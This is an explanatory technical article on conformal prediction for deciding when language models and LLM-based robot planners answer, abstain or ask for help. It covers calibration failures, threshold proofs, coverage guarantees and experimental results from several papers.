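# Conformal abstention and asking for help in language models and robot planners

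## How a confidence threshold comes to carry a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of candidate answers that contains the correct one with a probability the user chooses beforehand. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published the first versions in 1998 and 1999. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models and to robots that use them to plan their next action. A language model will usually produce an answer even when it has no grounds for one, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. The system around it therefore needs a rule for when to answer, when to say "I don't know" and when to stop and ask a person. Conformal methods base this rule on a threshold for the model's confidence, which they set using labelled examples, often a few hundred, so that a chosen kind of error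 stays below a chosen rate.

A model's confidence scores are often inaccurate, so the simpler rule of answering whenever the score is at least 90 percent may produce more than one wrong answer in ten.

### Why the model's own number is not enough

A predictor is calibrated if, of all the predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Calibration is therefore a property of a whole population of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

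Language models provide two measures of confidence. One is the probability the model assigns to the tokens (word fragments) in its answer. The other is the number it writes when asked how sure it is. Companies often withhold the probabilities for their commercial models, so much of the recent testing concerns the written number.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. They graded the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and honestly says "25 percent" scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.103, tied for the best score and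 erred in the opposite direction, with too little confidence on all four types of question. No fixed discount on stated confidence would repair both models.

The same stated confidence can also mean different things from different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading quiz given to several companies' flagship models. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 and was right 97.1 percent of the time, while Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 97.8 and was right 84.3 percent of the time. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports larger gaps, with average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, though the questions were very hard for the models tested; Gemma-3-4B got only 16 percent right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how well models guess an author's age, the stated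 confidence of five out of six frontier models was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong.

Part of the cause is how developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after that step, using exam questions from 57 subjects. They measured expected calibration error by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. For the small Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 68 to 73 percent, but calibration error also rose, from 0.04 to 0.24. The other five models also became more accurate but less well calibrated. The models were also, on average, 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer that appeared as their own than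 in the same answer from a user, depending on how the researchers asked.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) traces this to how models are trained. Training on example text pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in that text. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well, so the model concentrates its probability on them even when they are only slightly better than the alternatives. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that benchmarks add to the problem, because most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected score.

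Models trained only to predict text can also be overconfident. In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) tested the OPT family of models on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. At each point in a sentence, they collected the likeliest next words until their probabilities added up to 0.9. These sets should have contained the actual next word 90 percent of the time, but they contained it less often, and the shortfall was largest where the model was most confident.

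### The rule

Split conformal prediction, the version that nearly all the systems in this field build on, leaves the faulty numbers as they are and measures, on labelled examples, where the cut-off has to lie. For a question with a fixed list of options it goes like this:

1. Fix a score, a number that tells how confident or uncertain the system is about an option. Here the score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the option, so a high score means low confidence.
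2. Collect n questions with known answers that played no part in training the model or designing the score. This is the calibration set. For each question, compute the score of the correct option.
3. Choose a target error rate α, the error rate the user is willing to accept. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". That score is the threshold.
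4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at or below the threshold. The options that remain are the prediction set.

The guarantee is that coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains a correct option, is at least 1 − α. If the calibration set is so small that k exceeds its size n, there is no k-th score to use as the threshold, and the rule keeps every option. With α = 0.1, this happens whenever n is below 9.

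Step 2 also implicitly relies on a correctness judge, which is the person, program or model that labels outputs right or wrong during calibration. An answer key is enough for multiple-choice questions, but a judge of free text can be mistaken, and the guarantee then applies to what the judge labels correct.

The rule only compares scores with one another and never uses p as a probability. If a model reported the square of every probability, such as 0.09 instead of 0.30, the threshold would shift with the scores and the rule would keep the same options. This is why coverage holds for any score, even one from a very bad model, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

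A bad score makes the prediction sets less informative, although the coverage guarantee still holds. If correct options often get tiny probabilities on the calibration questions, the threshold becomes so lenient that the sets include nearly every option. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. This is somewhat weaker than the usual statistical assumption of independent draws from one source. Such draws are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, which are not independent.

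If the correct answer to the new question were known, we could compute its score in the same way as the others, giving n + 1 scores. Assuming for now that no two scores are equal, exchangeability means the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list.

If the correct option's score ranks among the lowest k of the n + 1 scores, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score is larger and the option passes the threshold. If it ranks any higher, at least k calibration scores lie below it and the option fails. The chance of passing is therefore exactly k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this chance is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only raise coverage.

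The argument also explains the n + 1 in the formula. With 10 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the new score has eleven possible positions among the calibration scores. If the threshold were the ninth smallest score, because nine is 90 percent of ten, coverage would be 9/11, or 82 percent. The formula gives the tenth smallest score as the threshold, which raises coverage to 10/11, or 91 percent.

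The proof assumes nothing about the model's quality or the data's distribution. It requires only that the new case be interchangeable with the calibration examples, which can fail in several ways. If the calibration questions were also used to train the model, it has already fitted their answers, so its scores on them are too low and the threshold is too strict. Less obviously, choosing the better of two scoring methods on the calibration set also breaks the assumption, because the calibration examples influenced the choice and the new case did not. The most common problem in practice is distribution shift, where the calibration examples differ from the cases met in use. For example, a threshold calibrated on high-school science questions has no guarantee on questions about tax law.

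### Nineteen questions and a threshold of 0.70

With a calibration set of 19 multiple-choice questions and α = 0.1, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, an option stays when 1 − p ≤ 0.70, meaning its probability p is at least 0.30.

The usual policy is to act when the set contains exactly one option and to ask for help otherwise. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to a robot planner, and it works equally well for a program that answers questions. In the four cases below, the correct option is always A.

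| Case | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Options kept | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.86, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 | A | The system answers A, correctly |
| Ambiguous | 0.47, 0.41, 0.08, 0.04 | A and B | The system asks; a person picks A |
| Empty set | 0.28, 0.27, 0.24, 0.21 | none | The system has no candidate and asks or abstains |
| Confidently wrong | 0.03, 0.92, 0.03, 0.02 | B | The system answers B, and no question goes out |

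The empty set is a sensible result because it means that no option looks as plausible as correct options usually do. How often it occurs depends on the threshold. With a cut-off at p ≥ 0.60, two options could never both be included, and the ambiguous question in the table would also produce an empty set.

The last row is the dangerous one because the method cannot distinguish it from the first. In both, only one option has a high probability, so the system goes ahead without asking. The guarantee limits how often such errors can occur. Every confidently wrong answer is a case where the set missed the correct option, and misses make up at most 10 percent of cases on average. Suppose the model were confidently wrong on 3 of the 19 calibration questions, giving the correct option a probability of about 0.03 each time. The 18th smallest score would then be about 0.97, and the system would keep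 every option with a probability of 0.03 or more. In the last row, the set would now include A, and the system would ask. But the model's overconfidence would also make the system ask needlessly about the easy question in the first row, where three options meet the new threshold.

### Four rates that are easy to confuse

A system abstains when it chooses to give no answer of its own, whether it says "I don't know" or passes the question to a person. The answer rate is the share of inputs on which it answers or acts. The joint error rate is the share of all inputs that it answers wrongly. The error rate among answers, also called selective risk, is the share of its answers that are wrong.

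Coverage limits the joint error rate under the rule above, because a wrong single-option set is one kind of miss. It does not determine how often each kind of miss occurs. In the table, the empty set and the confidently wrong answer both count as misses, though only the wrong answer does harm. A set of two options that omits the right one is also a miss. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) shows that, for questions with two possible answers, calibration choices with similar coverage can differ considerably in how often the system commits to an answer, defers, or commits to the wrong answer. The paper's remedy is to count these outcomes directly on a second set of labelled examples that was not used for calibration.

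Coverage also does not limit the error rate among answers. If a system answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 8 of those wrong, its joint error rate is 8 percent, which is below a target of 10 percent. But 20 percent of its answers are wrong, and that is the error rate for a user who sees only the answers.

The two rates can even rank systems differently. Sánchez also had models look for facts in a large folder of financial documents, and recorded separately the answers that they gave freely and those that came only once their search budget had closed. Count the latter as abstentions. GPT-5.6-sol then answered about 80 percent of the time, with a joint error rate of 9.8 percent. Fable 5 answered less than half the time, with a joint error rate of 5.7 percent, which looks much safer. Among the answers that each gave freely, however, 12.2 percent of GPT-5.6-sol's were wrong and 13.0 percent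 of Fable 5's. Fable 5 had the lower joint rate because it answered less. (Neither system used a conformal threshold; the arithmetic is the same.)

Many later methods differ from split conformal prediction mainly in the quantity they control. Conformal risk control, for instance, controls other measures of loss instead of how often the set misses the correct option.

### What the 90 percent is an average over

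The guarantee proved above is marginal, which means it holds on average over calibration sets and new cases together. Someone who draws 19 fresh calibration questions for every new question will see 90 percent coverage in the long run. But nearly all developers calibrate once and then use the same threshold thousands of times. If their 19 questions happened to be unusually easy, coverage with that threshold could be below 90 percent.

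For independent draws and scores without ties, the size of this risk has an exact formula. The coverage that one particular calibration set delivers follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1:

coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Coverage falls below some level t exactly when at least k of the n calibration scores land in the lowest fraction t of the score distribution. Each score lands there with probability t, so the probability that coverage falls below t is the probability of getting at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that comes up heads with probability t.

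In the worked example, actual coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, whose mean is 0.90, as it should be. But coverage has a 42 percent chance of falling below 0.90, a 20 percent chance of falling below 0.85, and an 8 percent chance of falling below 0.80. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, work out the case of 30 examples, where the chances of falling below 0.85 and 0.80 drop to about 15 and 4 percent. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. At 400 examples the standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points, which is why calibration sets in this field tend to have a few hundred examples.

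A calibration-conditional guarantee holds, with high probability, for the one calibration set actually collected. It requires a higher position in the sorted list of scores, so that coverage reaches the target for all but a small fraction of possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and allow a 1 percent chance that the calibration set gives coverage below the target. For a 90 percent target, the Beta formula then gives the 374th smallest score as the threshold, while the marginal rule gives the 361st. The higher threshold keeps more options, so the system asks for help more often.

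Nineteen examples are too few for the stronger guarantee. Even with the threshold set at the largest of the 19 scores, the probability of achieving at least 90 percent coverage is only about 86 percent. Raising that probability to 99 percent requires at least 44 examples. The guarantee also requires the examples to be independent, not just exchangeable. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) explains that Learn Then Test, a procedure for setting several thresholds at once, gives this calibration-conditional kind of guarantee.

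Neither guarantee gives users what most of them would like, which is a 90 percent chance of being right about the particular question they ask. Suppose nine in ten questions are easy, and the sets contain the right answer for 98 percent of the easy questions but only 18 percent of the hard ones. Average coverage is then 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 18 = 90 percent, so the guarantee holds even though the sets miss the right answer for 82 percent of hard questions.

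More data or a better method would not close this gap in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage for each individual input under any data distribution must include each possible answer with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1, such a method can do no better than a procedure that ignores the question and returns every possible answer 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. Free-text questions are not continuous, but they repeat too rarely for anyone to collect calibration examples for each one.

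If easy and hard questions can be told apart beforehand, a developer can sort the calibration set into those groups and compute a separate threshold for each, so that coverage holds within every group. Each group then needs enough labelled examples of its own. With α = 0.1, a group with fewer than nine gets the trivial set that contains every option, so the system asks for help on every question in that group.

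## Saying "I don't know" in question answering

Split conformal prediction needs a fixed list of options to keep or discard, which an open question doesn't have. A simpler system for open questions produces one answer, then decides whether to give it or say "I don't know". Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, built such a system and worked out how to set the threshold for that decision.

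### Counting how often the model agrees with itself

The model first answers at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. It then answers the same question ten more times at temperature 0.9, where its choice of token is partly random. The score is the number of those ten answers that agree with the first, so a high score means high confidence. The system gives the first answer if the score reaches a threshold λ and abstains otherwise.

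Two answers can mean the same thing while sharing few words, so the system uses the model to compare them. It gives the model the question and two answers and has it rate their similarity from 0 to 10. A rating above a cut-off counts as a match. Comparing the first answer with ten alternatives this way takes ten extra calls per question. Another version takes one call by listing all ten alternatives in a single prompt and having the model count how many mean the same as the first answer. The system then averages the possible counts, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. This expected match count can be a value such as 7.3, which allows finer thresholds than whole numbers do, but computing it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

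The obvious alternative is the log-probability of the first answer, which needs no extra samples but penalizes long answers. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a hundred-token answer has a probability of 0.006. One of the test questions asks when Jennifer could have gone to the library, given where various people saw her that day. The reference answer is "1pm to 4pm". The model's answer goes through every sighting before giving the same hours, and the extra words lower its probability without making it less correct. The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by the answer's length, but in these experiments that never beat the plain log-probability.

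Agreement has a different weakness, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. If the model gives the same wrong answer all eleven times, the score is 10, just as it would be for a consistent correct answer.

### Nine wrong answers in 199

To set the threshold, run the whole procedure on n calibration questions with known answers, and record each score and whether the first answer was right. For any λ, this shows how many calibration questions the system would have answered wrongly. The system then uses the lowest λ that satisfies

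(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The lowest such threshold allows the most answers. With n = 199 and α = 0.05, the system may give at most 9 wrong answers on the calibration questions, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. The joint error rate is then at most 5 percent, averaged over calibration sets and new questions.

This is a case of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) to handle errors other than a missed option. The user defines a loss, a number that measures how bad an outcome is. Here the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. If the loss is instead 1 whenever a prediction set misses the correct option and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to split conformal prediction. The loss can also be a fraction, such as the share of a gut polyp's pixels that an image model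 failed to mark. In a test using that loss, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10 percent, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87 percent.

The proof resembles the one for prediction sets. Add the new question to the 199 calibration questions and suppose its correct answer is known. Let λ′ be the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most 10 of the 200 questions wrongly. Shuffling the questions would not change λ′, and under exchangeability the new question is equally likely to be any of the 200. So the chance that it is one of those the system answers wrongly at λ′ is at most 5 percent.

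In practice, we don't yet know whether the answer to the new question is right, so the rule counts it as one of the ten allowed wrong answers. This is the "+ 1". The threshold it picks is therefore λ′ or higher. Raising the threshold can turn a wrong answer into an abstention but can never create a new wrong answer, so the error rate is no higher than at λ′.

That last step requires that the loss never rise as the threshold rises. The loss meets this condition here because the system picks its answer before it applies λ. If a stricter threshold also led the system to choose a different answer, the new answer could be wrong where the old one was right, and the proof would fail. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that sometimes rise with the threshold and for which the rule's average loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also give a repair, which replaces the loss at each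 threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one, but this helps only when the loss almost never rises. The error rate among the answers given rises whenever the system withholds a correct answer, so controlling it requires other methods, which the next section describes.

With very few calibration examples, the rule permits no answers. At α = 0.05, this happens with fewer than 19 questions, even if there are zero wrong answers. With more examples, the rule is only slightly more cautious than it needs to be. For independent data and finely graded scores, the average loss is at most 2/(n + 1) below the target, or one percentage point for n = 199. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) presents a version that is never more cautious than the original and can bring the average loss closer to the target. In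 an image-labelling test with 50 calibration examples and a target of 15 percent, it raised the average loss from 14.21 to 14.95 percent and reduced the average number of labels per image from 10.77 to 8.92.

### An average, or near-certainty about one threshold

The 5 percent guarantee is marginal, so a single calibration set can give a threshold whose true joint error rate is above 5 percent. If the scores are finely graded, the chance of this is 46 percent for a set of 199 questions, by the same coin-toss reasoning as for coverage.

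A calibration-conditional guarantee needs a stricter limit on wrong answers. Suppose the developer accepts a 5 percent risk of choosing a bad threshold. If the true joint error rate were 5 percent, 199 questions would produce five or fewer wrong answers 6.4 percent of the time, and four or fewer 2.7 percent of the time. The limit is therefore 4 wrong answers instead of 9. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues get this kind of guarantee from several confidence bounds, and their Hoeffding–Bentkus bound gives the limit of 4. Cruder bounds are much more conservative. The plain Hoeffding bound adds a margin of 8.7 percentage points at n = 199, which exceeds the 5 percent target, so the system would never answer.

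They also prove a guarantee that builds on the rule for averages. The method splits the calibration set into three parts, finds a threshold on each, and uses the highest. With 95 percent probability, the joint error rate is then below 2.72 times the target. To bring that bound down to 5 percent, each part has to aim for 1.8 percent, which allows no wrong answers when each part has 66 questions. The researchers thought this too conservative to include in their experiments.

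### What happened with Gemini Pro

The experiments used Gemini Pro, a Google model that was current in early 2024, so the error and answer rates below come from a much weaker model than today's.

One dataset was 1,000 trivia questions with short answers from TriviaQA. The other was Temporal Sequences, 4,000 puzzles like the one about Jennifer, some with long answers. The researchers held out 20 percent of each dataset for testing and drew calibration sets of various sizes from the rest, ten times per size. The table gives average results for the rule above with the largest calibration sets, 800 trivia questions and 3,200 puzzles. The last column is the joint error rate divided by the answer rate.

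| Dataset and target | Score | Joint error rate | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 59.5% | 2.5% |
| | Expected match count | 3.5% | 66.9% | 5.2% |
| | Log-probability | 3.8% | 38.6% | 9.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 6.5% | 88.8% | 7.3% |
| | Expected match count | 8.2% | 88.3% | 9.3% |
| | Log-probability | 8.4% | 78.1% | 10.8% |
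| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 0% | – |
| | Expected match count | 7.1% | 34.7% | 20.5% |
| | Log-probability | 6.2% | 45.6% | 13.6% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 13.4% | 86.0% | 15.6% |
| | Expected match count | 14.2% | 88.5% | 16.0% |
| | Log-probability | 14.3% | 62.9% | 22.7% |

Every joint error rate is below its target. On the puzzles, agreement, measured by the expected match count, is clearly a better score than log-probability. At the 5 percent target, the system answered 67 percent of the puzzles when it used the expected match count and only 39 percent when it used log-probability.

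On the trivia questions, the system refused every question when it used the match count with a 10 percent target. More than 10 percent of the calibration questions had a wrong first answer that all ten samples agreed with. Excluding those answers required a threshold of at least 11, which no answer could reach with ten samples. The guarantee still held, because a system that never answers gives no wrong answers. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which applies the same rule to votes among several chains of reasoning, also points out that always abstaining satisfies the bound.

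With the expected match count, the system did answer some trivia questions at the 10 percent target, but only about a third of them. Of those answers, 20.5 percent were wrong, compared with about 20 percent in runs where it answered nearly every question, so abstaining at random would have done as well. Moving from the 20 percent target to the 10 percent one halved the joint error rate, as it should, but it did so by cutting the number of answers by more than half, and the remaining answers were less reliable on average. Log-probability had a similar problem at the 20 percent target, where 22.7 percent of the answers were wrong.

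The gap between the joint error rates and the targets is also not a safety margin. For the expected match count on TriviaQA at the 20 percent target, the left-hand side of the rule came to 19.7 percent on the calibration questions, while the error rate on the test questions was 14.2 percent. The roughly 200 test questions seem to have been easier, perhaps by luck.

The "+ 1" matters mostly for small calibration sets. The researchers compared the conformal rule with a naive one that takes the lowest threshold whose error rate on the calibration set is at most α. With ten calibration puzzles, a 5 percent target and the expected match count, the naive rule had an error rate of 7.9 percent on the test puzzles. The conformal rule abstained on every test puzzle, as it must with fewer than 19 calibration examples. With 3,200 calibration puzzles, the two rules were nearly identical.

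Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report little difference between the average guarantee and the better high-probability ones, but some of their figures for small calibration sets do not fit the bounds they state. With ten calibration examples and no errors, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound shows only that the error rate is probably below 26 percent. A system with a target error rate of 10 percent should then abstain on everything, yet the reported answer rate with the expected match count is about 80 percent. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much the stronger guarantee lowers the answer rate.

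### Deciding automatically that an answer is wrong

Because there are thousands of questions, all these error rates have to rely on a program that judges whether an answer is correct by comparing it with the reference answer.

For TriviaQA, the researchers accepted an answer if it contained at least half the words of the reference answer. This test made no mistakes on 100 pairs that they checked by hand. On 100 pairs from Temporal Sequences, it made 13 mistakes, and the F1 score, a common measure of word overlap that also penalises extra words, made 45. For Temporal Sequences, they therefore had Gemini Pro rate the similarity of the two answers and accepted ratings of 7 or more, which gave 4 mistakes in 100.

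The threshold on that rating, β, can itself be calibrated. Call it a false match when the judge accepts an answer that a person has marked wrong. Raising β can only remove matches, so false matches never increase, and conformal risk control applies. On n hand-checked pairs, choose the lowest β for which

(false matches + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This follows the paper's description in words. The paper's formula does not appear to match that description, because it counts all the pairs that the judge rejects, and that number grows with β.

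The judge either rejects a wrong answer or accepts it as a false match, so the true error rate is at most the measured rate plus the false-match rate. For TriviaQA, the judge made no mistakes in 100 pairs, which bounds the false-match rate at 1/101, about 1 percentage point. For Temporal Sequences, it made four, which gives a bound of 5/101, just under 5 points. If the judge's labels set the abstention threshold for a target of 5 percent, the system's guarantee about real errors on the Temporal Sequences puzzles is therefore closer to 10 percent than to 5. Still, checking a hundred pairs by hand measures a weakness that most evaluations ignore, and wrong labels can do harm, as a later case with database queries illustrates.

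### Later tests of agreement and entropy

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models repeat their mistakes. It calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong first answer. Among other scores, the paper tests semantic entropy, which is closely related to the match count. Semantic entropy measures how evenly the sampled answers spread across groups with the same meaning. It is zero if all the answers fall into one group, and a high value means uncertainty.

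The AUROC of an uncertainty score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing gets 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on ordinary errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can fall below 0.5 because the samples for a self-consistent error all agree in meaning by definition, which gives minimal entropy, while the samples for a right answer sometimes vary. In the Qwen and Llama families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, ordinary errors became much rarer with size, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

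*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares two Qwen3 models with and without extended reasoning before they answer, keeping everything else about each model the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem coincided more often in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, for example, the rate rose from 38 to 51 percent for the smaller model and from 30 to 49 percent for the larger. Reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. Unanimous wrong answers are therefore not necessarily more common in a reasoning model, but when such a model is wrong, its samples are less likely to disagree.

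In the smaller model, a higher log-probability pointed to a correct answer with reasoning off, but to an error with reasoning on. Conformal calibration would keep its guarantee with the reversed score, but the system would first withhold the answers most likely to be correct. A threshold calibrated in one mode and used in the other would lose the guarantee, because switching modes is a distribution shift.

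On hard questions, high agreement among a model's samples can be weak evidence that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that agreement and correctness correlate only weakly, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The correlation was weakest for a frontier model, which was wrong on 48 percent of the graduate-level science questions where at least 80 percent of its samples agreed. Althoubi identifies the model as GPT-4.1, which is no longer recent, and notes that part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from a preference for certain answer positions.

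The consequences for abstention are clearest at strict targets. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and medical questions. When one of the models, Ministral 8B, answered biomedical questions, no threshold on an entropy score brought the error rate among its answers below about 15 percent unless the system stopped answering almost entirely. When the researchers tuned the threshold on a calibration set to meet a stricter target, the error rate on new questions was well above that target. They did not use a conformal correction, which would have led to more abstention, as it did for the match count on TriviaQA, without making the score any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

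Their remedy is a second score from a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy was the better detector for Llama (an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.81) and the probe was better for Qwen (0.89 against 0.84). Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had near-zero entropy, but the probe still gave them different scores. Combining the two improved most results. The main exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where the probe was unreliable. The tests covered only short answers and small models.

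A second model can also help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. When they added a probe on another model's activations, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88, even though they had trained the probes on a different set of questions. It is unclear how far this carries over to stronger models, because *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found in an exploratory check that confident errors often recur across models from different companies.

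Log-probability is still not the better choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared scores at the same answer rate on three models and three sets of factual questions. When the system abstained based on log-probability, 59 percent of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 85 percent for semantic entropy. A model trained specifically to abstain did about as well as semantic entropy. The researchers also found that further training for accuracy improved the models' answers but often weakened these built-in scores, most of all in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe refitted after the training held up much better. A developer who updates the model therefore has to recalibrate the threshold and may have to replace the score.

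## Controlling the error rate among the answers given

A system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 of them wrong has a joint error rate of 4 percent, although 40 percent of its answers are wrong. The conformal risk control rule permits this. A limit on the error rate among the answers given is harder to guarantee.

### Why a stricter threshold can make the rate worse

Suppose the system raises its threshold on a confidence score and withholds the 20 least confident of the 100 answers above. If all 20 were wrong, the error rate among answers falls from 40 to 25 percent. If all 20 were right, 40 of the remaining 80 answers are wrong and the rate rises to 50 percent, while the joint error rate stays at 4 percent. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among answers only when the withheld answers are wrong more often than the remaining ones. With a good score they usually are,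 but this isn't guaranteed at every threshold.

The proof behind conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, show a case where this condition fails. They assign a loss of 1 − α to a wrong answer, −α to a right answer and 0 to an abstention. The average loss is then zero or less exactly when the error rate among answers is at most α. With α = 0.1, nine right answers offset one wrong one. But when a stricter threshold withholds a right answer, its loss rises from −0.1 to 0, so the proof doesn't apply.

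Lin and Dong propose a rule whose guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without bound. Their experiments support it only weakly, because some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. On medical multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B gives about 9.6 wrong answers per 100 questions when it answers the 50 percent it is most confident about, but only 7.7 when it answers the top 55 percent. Both groups are ranked by the same score, so the larger one contains the smaller and should include at least as many wrong answers.

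At a strict threshold the system answers few calibration questions, so the observed error rate is unreliable. A system that is wrong 30 percent of the time still has a 17 percent chance of getting five answers in a row right. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that looks good enough will often pick one whose observed error rate was low by chance.

### A confidence bound for every threshold

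Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, deal with both problems by putting a confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold. Their score measures uncertainty, so the system answers when the score is at or below a threshold t, and a higher t means more answers. The rule has four steps:

1. Before looking at the calibration labels, fix a list of K candidate thresholds.
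2. For each threshold, count the calibration questions that the system would answer and how many of those answers are wrong.
3. From these two counts, compute an upper bound on the true error rate among answers. Each bound may fail with probability at most δ/K, where δ is the accepted risk of choosing a bad threshold.
4. Use the highest threshold whose bound is at most α. If there is none, the system does not answer at all.

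For one fixed threshold, the number of wrong answers behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, with the true error rate as the chance of heads. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest error rate at which seeing so few wrong answers would still have probability at least δ/K. Each of the K bounds fails with probability at most δ/K, so all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound for the chosen threshold then holds however the choice was made, and whether the error rate rises or falls from one threshold to the next. The guarantee is calibration-conditional. Dong and Shinnou state it for exchangeable data, but their proof uses independent draws.

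With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 20 candidate thresholds, each bound must hold with 99.75 percent confidence. If the system would answer 200 calibration questions at some threshold, that threshold passes only if at most 8 of the answers are wrong, an observed error rate of 4 percent. With a single candidate threshold, the limit would be 12. Under the cruder Hoeffding bound, the threshold would fail even if all 200 answers were right. Under the Clopper–Pearson bound, 57 answers are enough for a threshold to pass if none are wrong.

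The paper's theorem does not cover its printed algorithm. The algorithm tests every score in the calibration set as a threshold, allows each test the full error probability δ instead of δ/K, and picks the highest threshold that passes. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which allows δ for each test but goes through the thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can then pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, which has probability at most δ. If the search continues after a failure, later bad thresholds can also pass, so this bound no longer holds.

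In Dong and Shinnou's experiments, error rates mostly stayed within the targets. They tested seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with semantic entropy as the score. They split the data at random 100 times. With a 10 percent target and the Clopper–Pearson bound, the average error rate among the answers given was between 7.1 and 9.2 percent. With a 5 percent target on TriviaQA, the Hoeffding bound gave no usable threshold in any split for six of the seven models.

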